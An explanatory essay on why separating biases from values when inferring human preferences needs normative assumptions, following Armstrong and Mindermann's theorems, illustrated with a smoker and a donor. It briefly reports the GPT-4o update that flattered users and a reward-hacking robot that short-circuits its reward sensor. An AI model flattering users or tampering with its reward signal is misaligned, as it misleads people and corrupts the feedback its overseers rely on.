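# Why separating biases from values in inferred human preferences requires normative assumptions

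## Choices mix values with mistakes

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists have long done this using the idea of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson set out in the 1940s. It holds that someone who chooses one of two available things shows that they prefer it. From the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this harder to believe. They and their successors catalogued many errors that people make systematically rather than at random. People overrate what is vivid, put off what is unpleasant, and change their answer when someone rewords the question. A choice is therefore evidence about both a person's values and their errors, and an observer can't tell from the choice alone how much each contributed.

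A woman who smokes every day and says she wants to quit may in fact value smoking. Cigarettes calm her and get her out of the office with people she likes, she knows the risks and on balance accepts them, and she says she wants to quit because that is what smokers tell doctors and worried relatives. Or she may value being a non-smoker but keep failing to quit, because the craving is immediate, the illness is decades away, and every evening she believes that tomorrow will be different. According to the American public-health report *Adult Smoking Cessation*, 67.7% of US adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3% had tried within the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. These figures are consistent with both explanations, since quitting may be very hard, or many people who say they want to quit may not want it that much.

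Suppose a man gives $20 when a charity asks him to help one named sick child, and $10 when it asks him to support a fund for eight unnamed sick children. He may care about particular people more than about totals, and feel that he owes the named child something he does not owe a fund. Or he may care about children getting well, but respond more strongly to a name than to a number, and he would be embarrassed to see the two gifts side by side. Even then, it is unclear which gift was the mistake. He may have given the eight too little, or the name may have led him to give $10 more than he thinks right.

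The donor example is modelled on research in psychology. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a costly drug that would save either one child or a group of eight. When the appeal included ages, names and photographs, students offered about 84 shekels on average for the single child and about 43 for the eight. Without identifying details, the two averages were nearly equal. Kogut and Ritov attributed the effect largely to emotion and described it as one that may often lead to "non-normative choices", which treats it as a mistake. But each student saw only one version of the appeal, so no individual in the experiment favoured one child over eight. The effect may also not hold for people in general. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*,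 repeated a later experiment from the same paper with some 2,000 Americans and found no extra generosity towards a single identified child. They also cite earlier work that traced such giving to a sense of responsibility for the victim, which sounds much more like a value than a mistake. The man with the $20 and the $10 is therefore best thought of as one possible person, not necessarily a typical one.

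### Who needs to tell them apart

Separating the smoker's values from their mistakes is a practical problem for anyone building a system that learns what people want from records of what they did.

Recommender systems, the programs that pick the next post or video, are the clearest example. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party. A guest absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips, and the host refills it. The guest may be delighted, or may have been hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach, and the empty bowl looks the same either way. The host can therefore make the guest's evening worse despite good intentions, and a platform designed only to make users happy can fail them in the same way. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives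 a reason to expect the error to lean toward quick, emotional reactions. These are more frequent and easier to predict than considered ones, so they make up most of what a system learns from clicks.

Audits of real feeds partly support this. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected the ten posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each of 806 users first, along with the ten latest posts from accounts the user followed, and asked the users whether they wanted to see more posts like each one. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users with the users' own statements of their values. Posts from accounts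 that people chose to follow matched those values moderately well (an average rank correlation of 0.30), while the values the algorithm promoted had a weak negative correlation with them (−0.15). This is probably because people reply to posts they dislike, and X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted "like", though Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested that explanation causally.

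Both audits compare the feed with what users *say*. Someone who claims to value kindness but spends the evening quarrelling may be failing to live up to that value, or may enjoy quarrelling. The survey answer can settle which is true only if we have already decided to trust survey answers over behaviour. Economists have usually trusted behaviour instead, partly because people adjust their answers to please whoever is asking.

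Chat assistants raise the same difficulty. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as a thumbs-up on a reply. Users did give that feedback, but it doesn't establish that they valued being flattered, and OpenAI judged that they did not, or not for long. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its own assistant to behave, similarly says the assistant should foster only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". It also warns against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. An assistant that treats every cigarette as a mistake is also guessing what the smoker values.

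People also now take moral questions to chatbots in large numbers. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) raises the possibility that small differences in chatbots' advice could shift how generously whole populations donate, although in the experiment neither AI nor human advice changed what participants did when their decisions carried real stakes. The smoker could easily be one of the users described in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations. Over dozens of exchanges, these users asked an AI for permission and validation in matters such as spending, dating and substance use, and then adopted its verdicts as their own standards.

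If such an adviser has absorbed human patterns of judgment, it may repeat the donor's own pattern when advising him. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test*, language models' moral reasoning shifted with the framing of a scenario much as people's does, most markedly in GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. Removing every such pattern isn't neutral either, because, as *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* points out, somebody has to decide which biases, if any, a model should keep.

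### Policy, planner and reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem an exact form. A person's *policy* is the full pattern of what the person would do in every situation. Talking is something people do, so the smoker's policy includes lighting up after dinner and also telling her sister that she wants to stop. A *reward function* is a numerical description of what the person values, which gives each action in each situation a score. A *planner* is whatever turns the person's values into behaviour, and it contains all of their reasoning, ignorance and bias. Writing R for the reward function, p for the planner and π for the policy:

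p(R) = π

A *decomposition* of the policy is any pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function that satisfies the equation and so reproduces the observed behaviour.

The smoker's evening choices have at least two decompositions into a reward function and a planner. In one, smoking scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and her planner picks the higher score. In the other, abstaining scores 1, smoking scores 0, and her planner picks whatever will end the craving soonest. She smokes in both cases. The donor's choice can be decomposed in the same way. Either his reward function gives extra weight to a child he knows by name and his planner follows it faithfully, or his reward function weights every child equally and his planner gives the named child too much weight.

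A *bias* is a systematic way in which behaviour or judgment departs from what the person values or has reason to judge. Identifying a person's biases therefore requires some view of what the person values. If smoking really does score 1, the woman has no bias about smoking, but if it scores 0 she has a serious one, even though she smokes the same cigarettes in both cases. A *normative assumption* is a premise about what is valuable, rational or mistaken that does not come from observing behaviour. Examples are "addicts do not value their addictions" and "people value whatever they regularly choose".

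### Inferring values by running the planner backwards

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a high score under some reward function, usually one that its designers wrote. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program receives a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that would explain it. Engineers often prefer this to copying the behaviour, because a program that copies a mediocre driver will be mediocre too, while one that has inferred the driver's goals may achieve them better, including on roads the driver has never seen.

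The search cannot start without some assumption about the planner, since the same behaviour points to different values depending on how values turn into behaviour. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), methods of this family assume that people act optimally apart from some noise in their decisions. The usual way to write that down is *Boltzmann rationality*, on which people choose better options more often and make errors that are random rather than systematic. The probability of an action a in a situation s rises exponentially with its reward:

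P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · R(s, a))

The number β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always taking the best one. (When an action has later consequences, their expected value goes into the exponent as well.) For a choice between two options the formula simplifies, and the probability of choosing a over b is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(a) − R(b))))

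The Boltzmann assumption allows for occasional mistakes, which strict revealed preference does not, and it has fitted human behaviour better than perfect rationality on several data sets. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers who train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers typically use the two-option formula with a fixed β, and so treat every departure from a person's values as uniform noise. The formula describes a slightly odd person, though. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know exactly how good each option is and would make mistakes only when choosing.

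If the smoker values abstaining over smoking by one unit of reward and β is 1, the formula gives her a probability of 1 / (1 + e), or about 27%, of smoking on any given day. One day of smoking would therefore be unsurprising, but thirty in a row would have a probability of less than one in a hundred quadrillion. If she instead valued smoking more by one unit, the daily probability would be about 73%, and thirty days in a row would have a probability of about one in 12,000. Each day she smokes multiplies the odds that she prefers smoking by e, or about 2.7, so thirty days multiply them by roughly ten trillion. An observer who began the month with odds of a million to one that she preferred not to smoke would end it with odds of ten million to one that she preferred to smoke.

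Changing β does not correct the inference about her. With two options and any β above zero, the formula never gives the less valued one more than a 50% chance of being chosen, so however unreliable the observer takes her to be, a habit she gives in to on most days counts as a preference. A longer record does not help either, because every further day pushes the estimate the same way. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the example of a daily smoker who regrets it to argue that a model could predict such a person very well and still fail to identify what they value. If the donor keeps giving as he does, the same formula will score one named child above eight unnamed ones, and a fundraising system that relies on the result will put a single name in every appeal it sends him.

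If the woman does value smoking, the formula's inference is correct and her sister is wrong about her. But the formula cannot represent the possibility that she errs in the same direction every day, so using it assumes that she doesn't. Kleinberg and colleagues openly make the opposite assumption. They model a user with two minds, one impulsive and one far-sighted, and treat the far-sighted mind's preferences as the "actual" ones.

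Can a procedure that discounts "biased" choices and judgments tell which ones are biased without a normative assumption? One answer is that enough evidence, together with a preference for simple explanations, will single out the right decomposition. Another is to build what psychologists know about human error into the planner and use it to infer values. Some economists and philosophers prefer to rely on the choices people make under good conditions, when they are well informed, unhurried and not swayed by how the options are presented. For moral judgments, like the one behind the donor's two gifts, the corresponding tool is the debunking argument, which holds that a judgment loses its support because of what causes people to make it. Another option is to require only consistency and count a judgment as an error when it conflicts with the person's other judgments. Armstrong and Mindermann,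 who proved that a policy alone does not determine its own decomposition, argue that normative assumptions are unavoidable and that the task is to find a minimal set of them.

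## Why behaviour alone cannot separate the two

Armstrong and Mindermann begin with an ideal observer who knows the environment, meaning which situations exist, which actions are available in each, and how likely each action is to lead to each next situation. The observer also knows the person's entire policy, so seeing a smoker light another cigarette teaches the observer nothing new. A situation can include its own history, so the tenth evening without a cigarette counts as a different situation from the first. Real observers know much less, so they cannot infer anything from behaviour that the ideal observer cannot.

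The only things the observer does not know are the reward function and the planner. A reward function can assign any score from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. A planner can be any function, sensible or not, that takes in a reward function and returns a policy.

### Any values fit any behaviour

**Theorem 1.** For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

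*Proof.* Let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π.

The second half of the theorem applies when an observer fixes the planner first. If a planner can produce the observed policy, then by definition some reward function makes it do so. Observation therefore rules out a few planners, such as one that never produces smoking under any reward function, but it rules out no reward functions.

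Even planners that do take values into account can leave biases and values impossible to separate by behaviour alone. The proof, which Armstrong and Mindermann call trivial, can look like a cheat because its planner ignores values. For a less peculiar example, suppose the smoker lights up after dinner and also tells her sister that she wants to stop. The following four decompositions each reproduce both.

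| Decomposition | Smoke / abstain after dinner | Tell her sister "I want to stop" / "I'm happy as I am" | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | +1 / −1 | +1 / −1 | Picks the highest score |
| Tempted | −1 / +1 | +1 / −1 | Picks the highest score, except that during a craving it picks whatever ends the craving |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Returns smoking and "I want to stop", whatever the scores |
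| Contrary | −1 / +1 | −1 / +1 | Picks the lowest score |

Under the rational decomposition she likes smoking and likes keeping the peace with her sister. Under the tempted one she is telling her sister the truth. Most people would take these two seriously and laugh at the others, but all four give the same evening and the same conversation. Asking her to explain herself does not break the tie, since what she says is also part of her policy. (Armstrong and Mindermann do allow that the workings of a person's reasoning, as opposed to its output, might sometimes help, and illustrate this with a poker player.)

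A planner specifies what a person would do under every set of values she might have had, like a table with one row for each possible reward function. She has only one set of values, so her behaviour fills in only one row, and the observer does not know which row it is.

Suppose her only choice is whether to smoke after dinner, and one of the two options is better for her. There are two possible reward functions and four possible planners: do the better thing, do the worse thing, always smoke, and always abstain. Four of the eight pairs output smoking. She prefers smoking in two of those four and abstaining in the other two. An observer who starts by thinking all eight pairs equally likely and then sees her smoke learns something about her planner but nothing about her values. The same holds for any finite number of policies and reward functions, because each reward function fits the observed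 policy under the same number of planners.

In the language of probability, how strongly a policy supports a reward function depends on how likely each planner was to begin with:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summing over all planners p

Without the term P(p), the left-hand side has no value. The Boltzmann formula in the previous section could produce odds of ten million to one from thirty cigarettes because it gave all the probability to a single kind of planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Here the "is" is behaviour, the "ought" is the reward function, and an assumption about the planner has to connect them.

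### The cost of a wrong guess

Not knowing someone's values would matter little if a cautious helper could do nearly as well without knowing them. Regret, the value lost by acting on one reward function when another is the true one, measures how well a helper can do:

Regret(π, R) = (best total score available under R) − (total score that π earns under R)

Suppose a shopping assistant decides whether to put cigarettes on a smoker's order tonight, and she smokes if they arrive and abstains if they don't. If smoking scores +1 for her and abstaining −1, leaving them off scores 2 less than ordering them. If the scores are reversed, ordering them scores 2 less than leaving them off. The assistant's regret is how far its average score falls below the best available score, which is 1 in both cases. If it orders with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q if she values smoking and 2q if she values abstaining.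 The larger of these is at least 1 for every q, so no probability has a lower worst-case regret than a coin toss, which averages 0 and has a regret of 1 in both cases.

The coin toss is the simplest case of a general bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), a paper about programs whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Staying there is a bad choice if the shower reading is false, but leaving to bake cakes is a bad choice if the cake reading is false and the shower really is that good. Everitt and colleagues proved that when the signal could be corrupted in any way, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as that of the worst policy.

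The proof uses a mirror image. For every reward function R, consider −R, which has every score reversed. Whatever total a policy earns under R, it earns the negative of that total under −R, and the best total under −R is the negative of the worst total under R. When the two regrets are added, the policy's own total cancels:

Regret(π, R) + Regret(π, −R) = (best total under R) − (worst total under R)

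The right-hand side is the most that anyone could lose under R, and it does not depend on the policy. The regrets under R and −R add up to this maximum, so if both rewards are still possible, the policy's regret is at least half the maximum under one of them. For the smoker the maximum is 2, so that regret is at least 1. Everitt and colleagues scored rewards between 0 and 1 and so used 1 − R instead of −R, but the argument is the same. Armstrong and Mindermann can use it because, by Theorem 1, R and −R both remain possible whatever the person does.

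This is a bound on the worst case. An assistant that is justifiably 90% sure the smoker would rather abstain can leave the cigarettes off and expect a regret of 0.2, much less than with the coin. But it cannot get that confidence from her policy. Worst-case regret can also be higher than the bound. An assistant that commits to one reward function and picks the wrong one loses the full 2 every evening, which fits Armstrong and Mindermann's description of the potential regret as near-maximal.

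### Watching her somewhere else

Researchers knew long before 2018 that behaviour does not determine a unique reward function. But the ambiguities they knew about are much milder than the one between biases and values, and more observation usually reduces them.

The mildest ambiguity is a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it representational. Scoring four outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 leads to the same choices as scoring them 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so failing to tell the two scorings apart does no harm.

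Amin and Singh call the other kind experimental. If the smoker can only spend her breaks with the colleagues she likes by smoking, her behaviour at work is equally consistent with liking nicotine and liking company. An observer who assumes that she chooses optimally can separate the two by changing her surroundings, such as by giving everyone a break at eleven whether or not they smoke. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can set up any environment over the same situations and actions needs only a small number of experiments to recover an optimal agent's reward function, up to units. In a single environment, some ambiguity can remain however much data the observer collects, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function learned from one environment may then fail in another.

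Reward shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation and γ is the factor by which the person discounts each step into the future. If γ is 0.9, and Φ is 5 on the office terrace and 0 at the smoker's desk, going out to the terrace adds 4.5 to her reward. Coming back in one step later subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5. If she stays out, each step there subtracts 0.5, and these losses, discounted, add up to 4.5 over an endless stay. Every plan that starts at her desk has the same total discounted reward as before, so none of her choices changes.

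Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, presents an econometric theorem by Magnac and Thesmar. Under this theorem, shaping is the only ambiguity left once the observer knows the environment, the discount rate and the planner, which here is a forward-looking version of the Boltzmann formula. Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every situation in advance. For example, a well-known study of bus maintenance took the cost of replacing the engine as given. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this is "far from innocuous", because a wrong choice still fits the data perfectly but may mispredict what people do when circumstances change.

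A change of circumstances also exposes a shaped reward. Suppose an observer has concluded that the smoker gets a reward of 4.5 for walking to the terrace door, and one day the building manager locks it. If the observer were right, she would now collect 4.5 each time she walked to the door and never lose the 5 for coming back in, so the observer should expect her to spend the afternoon walking to it. She doesn't, so the observer drops the hypothesis. Rawat and Rust report a theorem by Cao and others that two sufficiently different environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant.

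Observing her at the locked door does not distinguish the four decompositions in the table. A shaped reward comes with a known planner, and together they yield a prediction about the new situation, which may be wrong. A decomposition of the full policy, however, already covers the locked door and every other situation an experimenter might arrange. For example, the contrary decomposition gives the lowest score to whatever she does when she finds the door locked. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore treat irrationality as a separate source of ambiguity, one that observing the person in many environments need not resolve.

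Two papers from 2026 reach similar limits by other routes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* considers two worlds that would produce the same archive of observations but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the archive behaves the same way in both worlds, so its probabilities of choosing correctly in each add up to at most 1, and it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. A longer archive of the same kind does not change this bound. *From Observation to Intervention* proves that, for one class of fixed biases, biased and unbiased users can stay indistinguishable from their actions alone, even across different environments. As a remedy for confirmation bias, it proposes intervening with a run of choices that carry no reward. This does not conflict with Theorem 1. A full policy already includes how the user would respond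 to such a run, and the response is informative only because the paper first specifies what form the bias can take.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) counts a data source as good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions it leaves open lead to the same result for that purpose. By this test, ambiguity about whether rewards are in dollars or cents is harmless, but ambiguity between the rational and tempted decompositions is not, because the assistant should order the cigarettes only under the rational one.

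### Preferring the simpler explanation

Theorem 1 allows any planner, and without some restriction on planners, no evidence can single out one decomposition. Similarly, infinitely many laws fit every past observation of the planets but make different predictions for tomorrow, and astronomers choose among them by preferring simple laws. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference for simplicity, Occam's razor, does not pick out the right decomposition.

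Simplicity here means low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself. A prior based on this measure typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit in its shortest description.

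The three decompositions that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate are about as simple as any other. In each, one half of the pair contains the whole policy π and the other contains almost nothing.

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the reward function, and the reward function is 0 everywhere.
- The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate score, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.
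- The anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest immediate score, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π does and 0 to everything else.

The indifferent, rational and contrary rows of the table are small versions of these, which look stranger when applied to the smoker's whole life. On the greedy reading, she has never made a mistake, so she wanted to lose her keys and misread the bus timetable. The anti-greedy reading implies that she has always chosen the worst action available to her.

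These degenerate pairs are simple (Proposition 7). If a pair (p, R) fits the policy, a short program can recover the policy by running p on R, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the policy. Another short program can build each degenerate pair from the policy, so none of them is much more complex than the policy. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. For example, if the simplest pair takes a billion bits and the extra programming takes 500, the correct decomposition takes at least a billion bits and each degenerate one takes at most a billion and 500.

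In the best case, then, the correct decomposition is 500 bits simpler than the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a gap of that size as a tie if it is below some constant c, which they leave to the reader's judgment. This is a slight weakness, because under a prior that halves with every bit, even a 20-bit gap changes the probability by a factor of about a million. The proposition shows only that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, not that the prior ranks them above the correct one.

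The results also depend on the programming language. Occam's razor would work perfectly in a language designed so that the correct decomposition is the single character "0" and every other pair takes pages to write. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "c-reasonable" language, in which turning a pair into one of its degenerate counterparts, or reversing its signs, adds at most c bits. Ordinary languages plausibly qualify, since finding the highest score in a list takes a short loop. A language built to favour the correct decomposition would not help anyway, because its designer would need to know that decomposition beforehand.

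#### Reversing the signs

By Proposition 8, the ambiguity remains even if we dismiss the degenerate pairs as silly. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every score and then does what p would do. If (p, R) fits the policy, so does (−p, −R), because the two reversals cancel. In a c-reasonable language, the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

The same reversal works on the tempted decomposition, the one her sister believes. Smoking now scores +1 and abstaining −1. The planner inverts those scores, tries to abstain, and gives in when the craving comes. So the smoker loves smoking, struggles every evening to avoid it, and fails out of weakness. This is absurd as psychology, but it keeps every detail of her cravings and lapses and adds only a couple of minus signs. An assistant that acted on it would order the cigarettes, and if the sister is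 right the regret is the full 2. The donor's two gifts also fit a reversed decomposition, in which he wants sick children to stay sick and his planner inverts that wish.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, an informal version of the argument, objected that a single everyday act is enough to rule out reversed values. The commenter had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of using it for self-harm. Armstrong agreed that particular reward functions are easy to reject, but answered that a great many wrong ones, simpler than the right one, would remain, and that tests strong enough to remove them all would amount to writing down the right one by hand. The commenter thought a few good tests might get close enough, and they did not settle the question.

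Regardless of how many tests it would take, the sandwich test relies on something that the policy does not contain. The reversed decomposition also predicts the sandwich, because it gives the sandwich the lowest score. The reason to reject that decomposition is the premise that people generally don't want to be stabbed, which is an excellent premise but also a normative assumption.

#### Other measures of simplicity

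Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program takes to run, so a measure that also penalised running time might count against the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner has to evaluate the reward function once for every available action, and this reward function runs the entire policy each time. Choosing among a hundred actions therefore means running the policy a hundred times.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider two complexity measures that penalise running time, one that adds the running time to the program's length and one that adds its logarithm. Neither measure rules out the indifferent pair, because its planner ignores the reward function and takes only about as long to run as the policy itself. For the greedy pair, they let the planner read the reward function's source code. The planner can then check whether the code is a wrapper around a policy and, if it is, run that policy once.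 The same method works for the anti-greedy pair. They only sketch the proof (Proposition 10).

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function also fails. If only the reward function has to be simple, the indifferent pair is selected, with a reward of 0 everywhere. If only the planner has to be simple, the greedy pair is selected. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a new degenerate pair could use the indifferent planner on weekdays and the greedy planner at weekends, dividing the complexity between planner and reward function in whatever proportion is required.

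These answers address particular proposals and do not prove that every measure of simplicity fails. Rohin Shah, who edited the series in which Armstrong's post reappeared, wrote in his introduction to it that the proof is suggestive but specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and does not clearly extend to every technique that machine-learning engineers use to favour simple models. Later work has tended to accept the result and look for other information. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), for instance, proposes learning from people's behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known.

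### What they conjecture but do not prove

Armstrong and Mindermann also make a stronger conjecture (Conjecture 9), that any reasonable decomposition of a human policy is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable decomposition here is one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational. If the conjecture is right, Occam's razor favours the degenerate decompositions instead of leaving a tie. A gap of 1,000 bits would make the reasonable decomposition less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ times as probable as a degenerate one.

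They offer informal arguments rather than a proof. They explain that a proof is hard to find because anyone who could define "reasonable" precisely would already have solved the problem.

A reasonable decomposition must contain a great deal of detail about error. In one experiment, Dan Ariely and others found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A decomposition that treats this "anchoring" as a mistake has to specify how large the mistake is for each person and product, including why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy pair needs none of this detail because it contains no mistakes.

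That alone does not establish the conjecture, because the policy is also enormously complex and might already contain all the detail. The main argument is that a reasonable decomposition needs information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann point to how much people's judgments about rationality vary. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which answer to the Allais paradox, a classic puzzle about choosing between gambles, is rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions in a survey also alters what people say they value. A decomposition that classifies the smoker's evening cigarette as a lapse or not therefore includes information missing from her policy about whoever made that judgment, such as the culture they grew up in or how someone put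 the question to them.

They add that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple rule to infer values from behaviour without finding one, and that this is some evidence that there isn't one.

These arguments make the conjecture plausible but not certain. The variation in human judgment shows that several decompositions are reasonable, and choosing one takes information, but possibly not much. Critics have also questioned whether reproducing the policy is the right test for a decomposition, and Kolmogorov complexity might do better under a stricter test. Propositions 7 and 8 don't depend on the conjecture. If it were false, simplicity would no longer count against the reasonable decomposition, but the sign-reversed version would still be about as simple.

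## Whether evidence and simplicity can separate them

Scientists routinely infer things they cannot observe. Palaeontologists reconstruct the lives of extinct animals from fossils, and physicists believe in electrons because of the trails they leave in cloud chambers. In both fields many theories fit the evidence, and researchers narrow them down by collecting more evidence and preferring simpler theories. If a smoker's values are hidden facts of the same kind, then separating them from her biases is ordinary empirical work, which may be hard but needs no premise about what is valuable or mistaken.

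### A comparison with physics

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate decompositions are nearly as simple as any other, but they only conjectured that the right one is much more complex. In 2019 a critic pointed out that the right one could still be simpler than the degenerate ones. Each degenerate pair contains the whole policy, and the shortest program that generates this policy might run the person's actual planner on their actual reward function. Each degenerate pair would then be the right decomposition plus a wrapper, and so slightly longer. With the 500-bit wrapper of the earlier example, a prior that halves with every additional bit would favour the right decomposition over each degenerate one by a factor of about 10¹⁵⁰.

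The critic thought the arguments for the conjecture did little to rule this out. A full account of someone's cravings and moods will be complicated, but so is the behaviour it has to reproduce, and only their relative complexity matters. Philosophers have not found a rule for inferring values, but physicists have not found a final theory either, and few people take that as evidence that simplicity is a bad guide to physics.

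The critic then ran the whole argument on physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L the laws of nature, and E everything that ever happens:

L(C) = E

This has the same form as p(R) = π, and it has degenerate solutions too. In one, the universe starts empty and the laws are a list of everything in E. In another, the initial conditions already contain all of E and the laws do nothing. Both are at most slightly more complex than the simplest solution, for the same reason as before. So if this argument rules out using Occam's razor to find people's values, it also rules out using the razor to find the law of gravity.

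Armstrong replied that perfect prediction would leave different things unknown in the two cases. A physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to discover. Someone who could predict what the smoker would do in every possible situation would still not know whether to put cigarettes on her shopping order. The critic answered that a physicist who knew all of history would still want to separate laws from initial conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently.

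Armstrong seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange, because a policy already specifies what the smoker would do in different circumstances. It doesn't specify what she would do if she had different values. An experimenter can drop a ball from one metre and then from two, changing the initial conditions under the same laws, but can't give the smoker new values while keeping her planner the same. Paying her to abstain, for example, changes only her situation.

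### Biases as extra information

Armstrong also argued that the right decomposition must be longer because it contains more information. Someone who had it could calculate how far a person's behaviour falls short of that person's own values in every situation. They would find a shortfall when the person pays more for a bottle of wine because of the last digits of their social security number, but none when the person pays more for chocolate that tastes better. The degenerate pairs provide almost no such information, because the shortfall is zero everywhere on the indifferent and greedy readings and the same at every step on the anti-greedy reading.

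He compared the decompositions to two compressed files. Both unpack into the same photograph, which stands for the person's behaviour, and a second image, which stands for their biases. The second image is blank in one file and detailed in the other. The file with the detailed image has to be longer unless that image follows from the photograph.

The critic objected that this begs the question. If the shortest program for the behaviour already works by running the right planner on the right reward function, then the second image comes free with the first. A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity makes the disagreement precise. Writing b for the full set of biases and π* for the shortest program that generates the policy, and ignoring a small constant:

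K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π*)

The last term is the length of the shortest program that can work out the biases from π*. The critic's hypothesis requires this length to be small, while Armstrong's argument requires it to be large. If π* has separate parts for the planner and the reward function, a few lines of code could extract the biases. If π* is more like a simulation of the smoker's neurons, extracting them could take a lot of additional information.

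Armstrong conceded that a short route from behaviour to biases is possible, but took the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people have only had ordinary descriptions of human behaviour to search through, never the shortest program for a human policy.

They also disagreed about reversed signs. The critic held that any theory has a twin with two cancelling inversions added, and that Occam's razor rules out the twin because it is longer. That works when one theory is clearly the other with something added. But a planner that seeks the lowest score, with smoking at +1, need not be longer than a planner that seeks the highest score, with smoking at −1. In physics, swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" on every electric charge changes no prediction, so physicists treat the choice as a convention. The sign is not a convention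 for a shopping assistant that acts to raise the smoker's score, because it determines whether the assistant orders cigarettes.

The critic did not actually believe that simplicity is sufficient. One worry was that the shortest program for somebody's policy might simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants, for reasons of their own, have written that policy out in giant letters. A more practical worry was that a good theory of the mind would probably not divide into a planner and a reward function. It would have many parts, and people would have to argue about which of them a helper should serve and which it should try to improve on. Another participant said they would be astonished if people had a reward in their heads that drove everything they did.

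Simplicity still helps in everyday judgments. Suppose a man gives to sick children only when his colleagues are watching. He may care about the children and have a separate excuse for each time he gave nothing, or he may want his colleagues to think he cares. Both explanations fit, and most people would accept the second because it is much simpler. But both assume that he pursues his goals fairly sensibly. Simplicity can help an observer choose among reward functions once the observer has settled on a planner, but the theorems concern an observer who has not settled on one.

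### What people say about their lapses

Smokers sometimes say things like "If I had any sense I'd have stopped years ago," which distinguishes what they value from how they behave. Another participant in the 2019 exchange therefore argued that such remarks are evidence about the decomposition itself, as well as part of the policy. Taken at face value, the remarks rule out the indifferent and greedy pairs, under which the smoker never falls short of her values. They also count against the anti-greedy pair, under which smoking is no more of a lapse than anything else she does.

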